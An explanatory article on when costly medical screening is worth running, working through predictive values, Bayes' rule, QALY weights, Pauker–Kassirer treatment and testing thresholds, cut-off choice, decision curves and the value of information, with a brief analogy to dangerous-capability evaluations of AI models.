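# The value of costly screening when a positive finding can be treated

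## What does a test change?

A medical test gives evidence about something nobody can see directly, such as a tumour too small to feel or a narrowed artery. Some people with the condition test negative, and some without it test positive. Testing also costs money, takes time and occasionally injures the patient. Decision analysis, the study of choice under uncertainty, assesses whether a test is worth running by comparing how people fare on average when doctors test first and act on the result with how they fare when doctors act without testing.

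The comparison depends only on how common the condition is, how often the test gives false positives and false negatives, how much treatment helps people who have the condition, how much it harms people who don't, and how much the test costs.

### Screening and diagnosis

When a man goes to his doctor with chest pain, the doctor orders a diagnostic test to find the cause. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms of a condition to find the few who have it. The National Research Council's *Medical Screening* (2005), a chapter by a US advisory body on a federal programme for people exposed to radiation, describes screening tests as relatively quick, inexpensive and intended for large numbers of apparently well people. The same test can often be used for both screening and diagnosis. A positive screening result is usually inconclusive, so doctors confirm it with further tests before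 making a diagnosis.

*A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022) gives breast screening as an example of finding cancer early enough for treatment to reduce deaths and illness. Cervical and colorectal screening instead look for precursors of cancer, so that treatment prevents the disease from developing.

Symptoms raise the pre-test probability, which is the probability, before the test result is known, that the condition is present. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a National Academies Press primer on probability for physicians, over 90% of men with typical angina, a chest pain closely tied to exertion, have coronary artery disease. The share is about two-thirds among men whose pain follows exertion less predictably, and it is usually far smaller in a screened population. According to the primer, doctors largely guess the pre-test probability for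 an individual patient. Screening has an advantage here because the pre-test probability is the prevalence of the condition in the population, which surveys can measure.

### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Researchers estimate both by comparing the test's results with those of a better, and usually more burdensome, method in the same people. For the exercise electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion, the better method was an arteriogram, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The National Academies Press primer reports that the exercise test was positive in about 70% of patients with disease on the arteriogram and about 15% of patients without it. The sensitivity was therefore about 0.70 and the specificity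 about 0.85.

Suppose 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a hidden condition, take a test for it with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. (These figures are invented.) Of the 100 people who have the condition, 90 test positive and 10 test negative. Of the 9,900 who do not, 495 test positive and 9,405 test negative.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 true positives | 495 false positives | 585 |
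| Test negative | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor summary of the table. *Clinical acceptance of software based on artificial intelligence technologies (radiology)* (2019) lists it among the standard measures, and here it is 9,495 out of 10,000, or about 95%. But a clinic that ran no test and called everyone healthy would score 99% while finding none of the sick people.

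Another single score, the Youden index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. People use it to choose a cut-off for tests that return a number, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error typically increases the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues against using the index this way because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, "which is almost never the case in medicine". The right cut-off depends on how each error affects the patient, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures.

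### What a positive result means

Someone who tests positive wants to know the chance that she has the condition. This is the positive predictive value, and it can be very different from the sensitivity. In the example, 585 people test positive and 90 of them have the condition, so the positive predictive value is 90/585, or 15.4%. The other 495 positive results are false alarms. There are so many, even with a false-positive rate of 5%, because there are 99 people without the condition for every person with it.

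The negative predictive value, the probability that someone with a negative result does not have the condition, is 9,405/9,415, or 99.9%. About one in 940 people who test negative has the condition.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Writing *p* for the pre-test probability:

positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

In the example, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 and the denominator is 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585, which again gives 15.4%.

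The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of that result in people with the condition, divided by its probability in people without it. For a positive result here, it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, so 2 of every 13 people who test positive have the condition. For a negative result, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so the odds fall to roughly a tenth of their starting value.

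The likelihood ratio is a property of the test, while the predictive value also depends on the population. With the same test, the positive predictive value rises to 88.5% in a group where 30% have the condition and drops to 1.8% in a group where one person in a thousand has it. Sensitivity is easy to confuse with predictive value, and medical journals add to the confusion. The National Academies Press primer criticizes the typical study for reporting how often patients with Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder, have weakness, when a doctor seeing a weak patient needs to know how often people who complain of weakness have Cushing's disease.

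Bayes' rule is a theorem, but its result is only as accurate as the numbers put into it. The calculation assumes that sensitivity is the same whatever the pre-test probability. According to the primer, this assumption can fail because a test may miss more cases when a disease is at an early stage. This is a particular concern for screening, which aims to find early disease but may rely on a published sensitivity measured in patients who were already ill.

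When doctors use a second test to confirm the first, the probability after the first result becomes the pre-test probability for the second. This is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. If they are, and the second test is as accurate as the first, then 81 of the 90 true positives and about 25 of the 495 false positives test positive again, and the probability of the condition among them rises to about 77%. The gain is smaller if whatever caused a false positive on the first test also causes one on the second. According to the primer, researchers seldom check whether the errors are independent. The running example uses a single test, and treatment directly follows a positive result.

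### Putting consequences on the same scale

Deciding whether a test is worthwhile requires weighing its errors as well as counting them, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally bad. Health economists mostly compare such outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality, from 1 for full health to 0 for death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.9 over those ten years adds one QALY, as does one that adds a year of life in full health. Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire (2009), in *QALYs*, trace the measure to the problem of dividing a limited budget among competing health programmes, which requires a common unit.

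The weights come from asking people. YHEC's *Utility Elicitation* lists three main methods for the general population: the time trade-off, the standard gamble and the visual analogue scale, where a person rates a state of health by marking a point on a line.

In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how many years of perfect health would be worth as much as ten years in a given state of health. The weight is the answer divided by ten. FPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, gives the example of a patient who answers three years, which gives a weight of 0.3. If that patient can expect to live three more years in the same condition, those years amount to 0.9 QALYs. Some severe and painful illnesses can receive weights below zero, which means the person considers them worse than death.

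The standard gamble offers a choice between living in a health state for certain and taking a risky treatment that brings either full health or death. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the person cannot decide between the two. If that happens at an 80% chance of full health, the weight of the state is 0.8. The answers therefore reflect how people feel about risk as well as the illness. RemNote's study guide *Quality-adjusted life year* also notes this difference from the time trade-off. A QALY weight summarizes stated preferences, and it can change depending on how people are asked.

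In the running example, treating a person who has the condition brings an average benefit (B) of 1 QALY compared with no treatment. This average includes people whose disease would never have harmed them (overdiagnosis). Treating a person who does not have the condition does harm (H) of 0.05 QALY, about 18 days of healthy life, through side effects, worry and needless procedures. The test's monetary cost and its burden on the person together equal a loss of 0.002 QALY per person, or roughly 17 hours of healthy life.

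So a true positive who is treated gains 1 QALY, and a false positive who is treated loses 0.05. True negatives and false negatives both end up where they started, less the cost of the test. False negatives miss the QALY that treatment would have given them, but they would have missed it without screening too. This is one reason to accept the National Research Council's remark that false negatives may be far less of a problem in screening than false positives. The remark holds less well if a negative result leads someone to ignore symptoms later.

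At these values, the harm of treating 20 people without the condition equals the benefit of treating one person with it. The ratio varies widely between treatments. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* gives an example in which doctors accept up to nine operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one.

### When a result matters

All of the benefit in the example comes from treatment. If the 90 people with true positives were told their results but not treated, the 10,000 people would be worse off by the cost of the test. A result matters only if it changes what somebody does, and the National Academies Press primer says a doctor should order a test only when its result could change the patient's care.

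A test can be informative without changing treatment. In one example, a man with typical angina has a 0.90 probability of coronary disease before an exercise test. An abnormal result raises it to 0.98 and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most physicians would start medical treatment at 0.76, so he receives the same care either way. When the pre-test probability is below one in a thousand, even a positive result may leave the probability of disease under 1%, and the doctor does nothing after either result.

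In the running example, the test result changes whether doctors should treat someone. Of 13 people who test positive, 2 have the condition and 11 do not, so treating all 13 gains 2 QALYs and loses 0.55. Treatment is worthwhile for this group even though most of its members do not need it. Among 940 people who test negative, only about one has the condition, and treating them all would gain 1 QALY and lose about 47. B and H together determine how likely someone must be to have the condition for treatment to be worthwhile, and a test can justify its cost only by moving people across that threshold.

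The change in care must also benefit the patient. The primer cites a 1982 analysis of middle-aged men with stable angina, in which those found to have severe disease gained about a year of life on average from an arteriogram followed by bypass surgery. If the surgery had not worked, an equally accurate arteriogram would have gained them nothing. The National Research Council puts effective treatment first among its principles of screening, and the radiation programme it was reviewing largely failed to meet that principle. On the evidence available then, early diagnosis of most of the diseases on the programme's list improved health little or not at all. A positive result could, however, change a person's eligibility for government compensation, and the council coined the term "compensational screening" to distinguish this purpose from the medical one.

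*A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical software. It proposes valuing a device by the expected outcome for patients when the device supports treatment decisions, relative to a reference way of deciding. Because a more accurate scan adds nothing if the treatment rule ignores it, the method separates improvement due to better information from improvement due to a better rule for using that information.

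Tests of AI models have the same structure. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to build a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers use the results to decide how to train, release and secure their models. The counterpart of treatment is mitigation, which lowers the risk from a dangerous capability through measures such as safeguards, tighter security, restricted access or withheld release. The same errors can occur. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as a dangerous capability that goes undetected, and a false positive as an overestimate of what the model can do.

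## When does a single test pay for itself?

A test is worth doing only if it does better than the best option without it. For a rare condition, that option is usually to treat no one, and for a common and dangerous one, it may be to treat everyone. In a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to choose between these two options, and in 1980 they added the option of testing. Each time, they solved for the probability of disease at which two options have the same expected utility, which is the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by probability.

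### Treating without a test

Suppose a doctor has no test and must either treat a patient or leave him alone. The probability that he has the condition is *p*. Compared with leaving him alone, treating him gains B if he has the condition and loses H if he does not, so on average it gains

*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × H

Leaving him alone gains nothing. The two options are equal when *p* × B = (1 − *p*) × H, which rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = H / B. At break-even, then, the odds of the condition equal the ratio of harm to benefit. Turning the odds into a probability gives the 1975 result:

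treatment threshold = H / (B + H)

In the running example this is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8% (odds of 1 to 20). At a prevalence of 1%, treating all 10,000 people would gain 100 QALYs for the 100 who have the condition and lose 495 QALYs for the 9,900 who don't. That is a net loss of 395 QALYs, so without a test the best option is to treat nobody.

B and H are both differences between outcomes, so making both outcomes in a difference worse by the same amount doesn't change the threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example with four costs: 95 for a disease that doctors miss, 15 for one they find and treat, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for a healthy person left alone. Treatment lowers the cost by 80 in a sick person and raises it by 5 in a healthy one, so the threshold is 5/(80 + 5), or 5.9%. If the costs of missed and treated disease both rose by 50,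 treatment would still lower the cost by 80 and the threshold would stay at 5.9%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer what doctors must believe about a treatment. Some patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, are allergic to the contrast agent that the definitive test requires. According to the National Academies Press primer, many physicians say they would start anticoagulants in such a patient at a probability of only 5 to 10%. If so, they must think the drugs help someone with an embolism 9 to 19 times as much as they harm someone without one.

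### Adding a test

Once a test is available, the doctor has a third option, which is to test first and treat only if the result is positive. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds that mark where this option is the best of the three. Writing T for the cost of the test, testing gains on average

*p* × sensitivity × B − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × H − T

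The first term is the benefit to true positives, and the second is the harm to false positives. At 1% prevalence, the running example gives 0.0090 − 0.0025 − 0.0020, or about 0.0045 QALY per person. Per 10,000 people, the 90 true positives gain 90 QALYs, the 495 false positives lose about 25, and the test itself subtracts 20, which leaves about 45. All of this gain is due to testing, since the best option without the test gains nothing.

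The testing threshold is the probability at which testing and doing nothing are equal. Setting the expression above to zero and collecting the terms in *p* gives

testing threshold = ((1 − specificity) × H + T) / (sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × H)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.0045/0.9025, or 0.5%. (That the numerator is also 0.0045 is a coincidence.)

The test-treatment threshold is the probability at which testing and treating everyone are equal. Compared with treating everyone, testing spares the true negatives a harm of H each but denies the false negatives their benefit of B each, and it costs T. The two options are therefore equal when

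(1 − *p*) × specificity × H = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × B + T

and solving for *p* gives

test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − T) / ((1 − sensitivity) × B + specificity × H)

This is 0.0455/0.1475, or 30.8%. Kohn's handout for medical students, *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (2009), derives the same two formulas differently. He calculates the loss from each option compared with treating exactly the people who have the disease. The loss is *p* × B if no one is treated and (1 − *p*) × H if everyone is.

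In the running example, doctors should do nothing if the probability of the condition is below 0.5%, test if it is between 0.5% and 30.8%, and treat without testing if it is higher. The gain from testing is zero at the testing threshold and rises with prevalence, because there are more cases to find, until it reaches about 385 QALYs per 10,000 people at the treatment threshold of 4.8%. Above that threshold, the alternative to testing is treating everyone, and the gain from testing shrinks as there are fewer healthy people to spare from treatment.

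De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, connect these formulas to Bayes' rule. If a test costs nothing, the testing threshold is the pre-test probability that a positive result raises exactly to the treatment threshold. In the example, the treatment threshold is odds of 1 to 20 and a positive result multiplies the odds by 18, so the testing threshold is odds of 1 to 360, or 0.28%. The upper limit for testing is 32.2%, which a negative result lowers to the treatment threshold. The cost of the test narrows this range to between 0.5% and 30.8%. At a prevalence of 0.4%, a positive result would still justify treatment, but the test is not worth running because it finds too few cases to cover its cost.

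Screening usually takes place near the lower end of the range, where the alternative is to do nothing. Malaria in West Africa is at the upper end. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*, an analysis of rural Burkina Faso, fever alone justifies treating a child where malaria is endemic and no test is available, because the disease can kill and the drugs are fairly cheap. A rapid test there has to do better than treating every feverish child. Its benefit is in identifying children who don't need the drugs, and its main danger is a false negative.

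### What moves the thresholds

Each row of the table below makes one input of the running example twice as bad. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.80 doubles the false negatives, and lowering the specificity to 0.90 doubles the false positives. The other rows double the cost of the test, double the harm of treatment, or halve the benefit of treatment.

| Change | Treatment threshold | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold | QALYs gained per 10,000 at 1% prevalence |
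|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 0.50% | 30.8% | 45 |
| Sensitivity 0.80 | 4.8% | 0.56% | 18.4% | 35 |
| Specificity 0.90 | 4.8% | 0.77% | 29.7% | 21 |
| T = 0.004 | 4.8% | 0.72% | 29.5% | 25 |
| H = 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.77% | 47.7% | 21 |
| B = 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 46.7% | 0 |

Sensitivity mostly affects the upper end of the range and specificity the lower end. When the condition is likely, the alternative to testing is to treat everyone, so each false negative is a sick person who would otherwise have been treated. When the condition is rare, nearly everyone is healthy, so false positives cause most of the harm. Screening programmes therefore gain more from better specificity than from better sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, doubling the false positives loses 25 QALYs per 10,000 people, while doubling the false negatives loses 10.

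A more expensive test narrows the range from both sides until the two thresholds meet at the treatment threshold. After that, no prevalence justifies the test. The highest cost at which the test can still be worthwhile for anyone is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × B × H / (B + H)

which comes to 0.040 QALY in the example, or about 15 days of healthy life. The first factor is the Youden index. This gives the index a meaning that it lacks as a general score: it measures how useful a test is to people who are exactly at the treatment threshold, where doctors have the least idea whether to treat.

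A more harmful treatment raises all three thresholds. Testing becomes less attractive at low prevalence, where false positives do more damage, and more attractive at high prevalence, where healthy people who test negative avoid the treatment.

The last row is the most worrying for a screening programme. If treatment adds half a QALY per case instead of a whole one, screening at 1% prevalence only breaks even, even though the test is just as accurate. If B is close enough to zero, no prevalence is high enough to justify the test. B is also usually the hardest input to measure, because finding out how much early treatment helps takes a trial that follows patients for years.

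### Where to put the cut-off

When a test returns a number, someone has to choose the cut-off. Teaching material from the University of California, San Francisco uses the example of white blood cell counts in newborns at risk of infection. In a study of 90 newborns with bacteria in the blood and 24,236 without, a count below 10,000 per microlitre had a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.95. That cut-off misses more than a third of the infected babies. Raising it to 15,000 would miss fewer but cause more false alarms.

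A graph of sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A strict cut-off is near the bottom left, with few positives of either kind, and a lenient one is near the top right. To find the best point, consider making the cut-off slightly more lenient. A few more people now test positive, all with results right at the cut-off. Some have the condition, and treating them gains *p* × B times the increase in sensitivity. The others lose (1 − *p*) × H times the increase in the false-positive rate. It is worth going on until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens where

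slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − *p*) × H) / (*p* × B)

The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of a result exactly at that cut-off. The rule therefore puts the cut-off at the result that brings a person's probability of disease to the treatment threshold. A doctor who sees the numerical result can skip the cut-off and compare each patient's post-test probability with the treatment threshold.

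The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) gives an example in which early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 year. If 10% of the population has the cancer, the best point on the council's curve has a slope of 0.90, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. If only 1% has it, the best point has a slope of 9.9, a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99%.

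Choosing the wrong cut-off can make a useful test harmful. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the cancer, using the cut-off that is best at 10% prevalence. The 80 true positives gain 40 years of life in total and the 1,683 false positives lose 84, a net loss of 44 years. The stricter cut-off misses 58 of the 100 cancers instead of 20, but it produces only 99 false positives. They lose 5 years and the 42 true positives gain 21, a net gain of 16 years.

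Maximizing the Youden index selects the point where the slope is 1. This is the best cut-off only if *p* × B equals (1 − *p*) × H, that is, if the prevalence equals the treatment threshold. At the low prevalence typical of screening, this cut-off produces too many false positives.

The 1980 thresholds assume fixed sensitivity and specificity, and so a cut-off that has already been chosen. Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the classic model therefore leads to too little testing, because its testing threshold is too high, its test-treatment threshold is too low, or both. On a graph of the expected gain from testing against *p*, each cut-off gives a straight line. A doctor who picks the best cut-off for each *p* gets the highest of these lines at that point, which is never lower than the line for one fixed cut-off. Letting the cut-off vary can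 therefore widen the range of *p* in which testing is worthwhile, but can't narrow it.

The council's example shows that the effect can be large. With the cut-off fixed at a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%, the testing threshold is 2.1% even if the test is free, so screening at 1% prevalence is not worthwhile under the classic model. With the stricter cut-off, the same test gains 16 years per 10,000 people at that prevalence, and its testing threshold is 0.24%. Mungan's criticism applies to tests whose cut-off doctors can change. If a laboratory reports only "positive" or "negative", the classic thresholds are correct for the test as doctors receive it, though the laboratory may have chosen a poor cut-off.

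### When doctors disagree with the formula

For tuberculosis (TB), doctors report treatment thresholds far above the calculated ones, which suggests that they don't weigh benefits and harms as the model does. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of patients with suspected TB whose sputum shows no bacteria under a microscope. The calculated treatment threshold is around a 2 to 3% probability of TB, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20 to 50%. In one of the studies, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5%, while a calculation from published data gave 2.7%.

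These professionals had ordinary views about the dangers of TB and its treatment. Their own estimates, when put into the formula, gave a threshold of 2.8%, so the disagreement must come from how people combine the estimates. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors regard a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Allowing for cost and this kind of regret raised the Rwandan threshold to 11.9%, which explains only part of the difference.

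Thresholds also vary so much between patients that a single published threshold for TB would be badly wrong for some of them. In a South African study of people with HIV, doctors decided whether to test, treat or do neither in a series of invented cases. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with possible TB outside the brain, and 79.6% for a stable one. Before counting the cost of the test, these thresholds make a rapid genetic test worthwhile when the probability of TB is between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable patient, and between 8.2% and 97% for the stable one.

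Treatment can also fail. Felder and Mayrhofer (2018), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, add a probability π that treatment works. Successful treatment gives a sick patient a gain of *s*d, and failed treatment leaves him worse off by *f*d than no treatment. A healthy person loses *s*h or *f*h in the corresponding cases. The treatment threshold becomes

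(π × *s*h + (1 − π) × *f*h) / (π × (*s*h + *s*d) + (1 − π) × (*f*h − *f*d))

The threshold is still H / (B + H), but B is now its average over success and failure, π × *s*d − (1 − π) × *f*d, and H is the corresponding average for healthy people. In an illustration that Felder and Mayrhofer use, a patient has ten years to live if treatment succeeds, seven without treatment and six if it fails, so *s*d is 3 and *f*d is 1. If treatment always shortens a healthy person's life by half a year (an invented figure), the threshold is 14% when treatment never fails and 33% when it works half the time. If it works less than a quarter of the time, nobody should have it. The model also gives the success rate a treatment needs at a given probability of illness. In this example, a patient with a 50% chance of being ill should accept treatment if it works at least 37.5% of the time.

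Felder and Mayrhofer suggest that the risk that treatment fails might explain why doctors' thresholds are so much higher than the calculated ones. This seems unlikely to be the main explanation for TB. A threshold of 2.5% means that B is 39 times H, and a threshold of 20% means that it is 4 times H. Failures would have to remove about nine-tenths of the benefit of treatment to explain even the lowest of the doctors' answers, and standard TB drugs cure most patients who take them. Their correction matters most when B is estimated only from successful cases. The running example's B of 1 QALY already includes failures, because it is an average over all people with the condition who are treated.

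For blood clots, the classic calculation errs in the opposite direction. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) considers whether patients who have taken anticoagulants for six to twelve months after a clot in a vein should continue. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, a relative risk reduction of 81.2%. The drug also caused bleeding, which Djulbegovic and colleagues describe as major, in an additional 4.8% of patients.

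If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, one way to set up the calculation is to say that treating someone with the disease prevents 81.2% of a 7.1% risk. The treatment threshold is then

harm of treatment / (relative risk reduction × risk of the outcome)

or 0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071), which is 83%. No guideline tells doctors to wait until they are 83% sure. The mistake, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, is that doctors diagnose this "disease" by finding a new clot, which is also the outcome that the drug is supposed to prevent. The chance of a clot enters the calculation once as the probability of disease and again as the consequence of disease. To avoid counting it twice, they take the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of the outcome without treatment:

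outcome threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

The threshold risk of another clot is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Patients above this threshold should continue the drug, and the average patient in the trial is narrowly above it, at 7.1%.

The 1975 formula gives the same answer if "having the condition" means being someone who will have another clot without treatment. For such a person, the drug prevents an average of 0.812 clots and causes 0.048 bleeds, so B is 0.764, H is 0.048, and H / (B + H) is again 5.9%. The formula therefore still works once the condition is defined this way. The paper's conclusion that sensitivity and specificity have no role when the diagnosis is certain holds only for tests of that diagnosis. A blood test that predicts who will have another clot still has false positives and false negatives, and the 1980 thresholds apply to it if the condition is the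 future clot.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh the two outcomes differently, by multiplying the harm by how bad a bleed is relative to a clot. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. The paper claims that this range fits current guidelines, which class a recurrence risk of 3% or less as low, 15% as intermediate and more than 30% as high. That claim is weak because, of these cutoffs, only 3% falls between 0.3% and 5.9%, and because the guidelines refer to risk over five years, while patients in the trial took the drug for six to twelve months.

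### Decision curves

Guideline panels usually set treatment thresholds without showing how they got them. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that thresholds used in practice have generally not been based on Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 formula. One of its examples is a US guideline that recommends preventive treatment for healthy women whose predicted risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.7%. By the formula, that threshold implies that treatment helps a woman who would otherwise get cancer about 58 times as much as it harms one who would not. The paper calls it curious that the guideline uses the same threshold regardless of a woman's age or other illnesses, since both may affect how much a wrong treatment decision harms her.

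Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 as a way to evaluate a test when people disagree about the threshold. It starts from the same expected gain as before. Dividing that gain by B leaves only the ratio H / B, and this ratio equals the odds at the treatment threshold. Leaving out the cost of the test for the moment, the result depends only on the threshold and on two counts from a study of *n* people:

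net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. In the running example, the threshold odds are 1 to 20, so 20 false positives offset one true positive. Among 10,000 people, 90 true positives and 495 false positives therefore give 90 − 495/20, or about 65 net true positives. Each is worth 1 QALY, and subtracting 20 QALYs for the cost of the test leaves 45 QALYs, as before.

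A decision curve shows this calculation for a range of treatment thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody. A higher threshold reflects more concern about unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 10%, where nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful treatment, the test's net benefit is 35 true positives per 10,000 people. The net benefit falls to zero at 15.4%, the positive predictive value, because a person who needs a higher probability than that to accept treatment would refuse it even after a positive result. Treating everyone is better than testing if the threshold is below 0.1%, the probability of the condition after a negative result. With the cost of the test included, testing is the best option for thresholds between 0.3% and 12.4%, so two doctors who set the threshold at 2% and 10% can agree to run the test.

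For a model that predicts each patient's risk, the analysis changes the cut-off along with the threshold and counts a patient as positive if the predicted risk exceeds the cut-off. This avoids the fixed cut-off that Mungan criticizes, but the predictions have to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the condition.

Reading the curve still requires B and H. Clinicians who follow the *decisionpanel threshold calculator*, a software guide, work out harm / (harm + benefit) from their own assumptions and then read the curve at that point. If they overestimate how much treatment helps, they will read it too far to the left, and the test will look better than it is. The counts also have to reflect the population in which doctors will use the test. Suppose researchers try the running example's test on 1,000 people with the condition and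 1,000 without. They will find 900 true positives and 50 false positives, which gives a net benefit of about 4,490 true positives per 10,000 people. In a screened population with a prevalence of 1%, the same test has a net benefit of 65 per 10,000.

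## What is a test worth when nothing can be done about a positive result?

If treatment does nothing for people who have a condition, B is zero and the treatment threshold is 100%. No positive result can then justify treatment, however accurate the test. Most real cases are less clear-cut. A treatment may help only a little, or a diagnosis may change how someone lives even though no treatment exists. Doctors may also treat people after a positive result when they shouldn't, in which case the test does harm beyond its cost.

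### Why free information cannot hurt

If a person can learn something relevant at no cost before choosing between several actions, and is free to ignore it, learning it cannot lower her expected utility. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) traces the published proof to a 1931 article by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had the result in unpublished notes, and David Blackwell extended it in 1951 to comparisons between experiments. Philosophers usually cite a 1967 paper by I. J. Good, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) argues that they have neglected Hosiasson's. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook spread the idea in business schools and showed how to calculate the expected value of a sample before paying for it.

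Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Write P(*e*) for the probability of result *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of action *a* given that result. Someone who chooses without the test gets

the maximum over *a* of the sum over *e* of P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

and someone who chooses after seeing the result gets

the sum over *e* of P(*e*) × the maximum over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)

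The first expression uses the same action for every result, while the second uses the best action for each, so no term in the sum can be smaller. If one action is best after every result, the two expressions are equal and the information is worth nothing.

In the running example, the best single action is to treat nobody, which gains nothing. Treating only the people who test positive gains about 65 QALYs per 10,000 people screened. That gain is the value of information, before subtracting 20 QALYs for the cost of the test.

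The theorem is about averages, so true information can still make a particular person worse off. In an example of Pettigrew's, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. If you learn that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and you go out. If it then turns out to be windy, you get 6 instead of 8. But over all three kinds of weather, checking for rain averages 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without checking. People treated after a false positive are like the person who went out in the wind.

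The proof assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule, maximizes expected utility, and will learn exactly one result from a fixed list of mutually exclusive ones. Pettigrew shows how she can lose if the possible results overlap. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a circle and each is equally likely to be the true one. She learns only that the true number is one of three neighbours, and it is always the middle one. She can bet on odd or even, winning 4 if she is right and losing 6 if she is wrong. Without looking, she would decline both bets. If the number is 1, she learns that it is 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way whichever number is true. She could avoid this by asking which number would have produced the set she was given. A laboratory that reports either "positive" or "negative" meets the proof's condition that results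 be mutually exclusive.

### How much does treatment have to help?

In the running example, acting on a positive result is worthwhile only if the treatment threshold is below the positive predictive value of 15.4%, which requires B to be above 0.275 QALY. B has to be above about 0.50 QALY for the test to be worth its cost as well. The table shows the results, in QALYs per 10,000 people screened, as B falls and everything else stays the same.

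| B | Treatment threshold | Value of information | Net gain if doctors respond in the best way | Net gain if doctors treat every positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 11.1% | 11 | −9 | −9 |
| 0.275 | 15.4% | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 0 | −20 | −36 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | −20 | −45 |

When B is between 0.275 and 0.50, the test is informative but not worth its cost. A doctor who already has the result should act on it, but shouldn't have ordered the test. Below 0.275, the result should not change what the doctor does, so the value of information is zero. At B = 0.1, a doctor who ignores positive results loses only the cost of the test, 0.002 QALY per person, while one who treats every positive loses about 0.0036.

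The loss is 0.002 only if a positive result does no harm when nobody acts on it. If the clinic tells all 585 people who test positive, and each loses 0.01 QALY (about four days of healthy life) to worry, the programme loses about 6 more QALYs.

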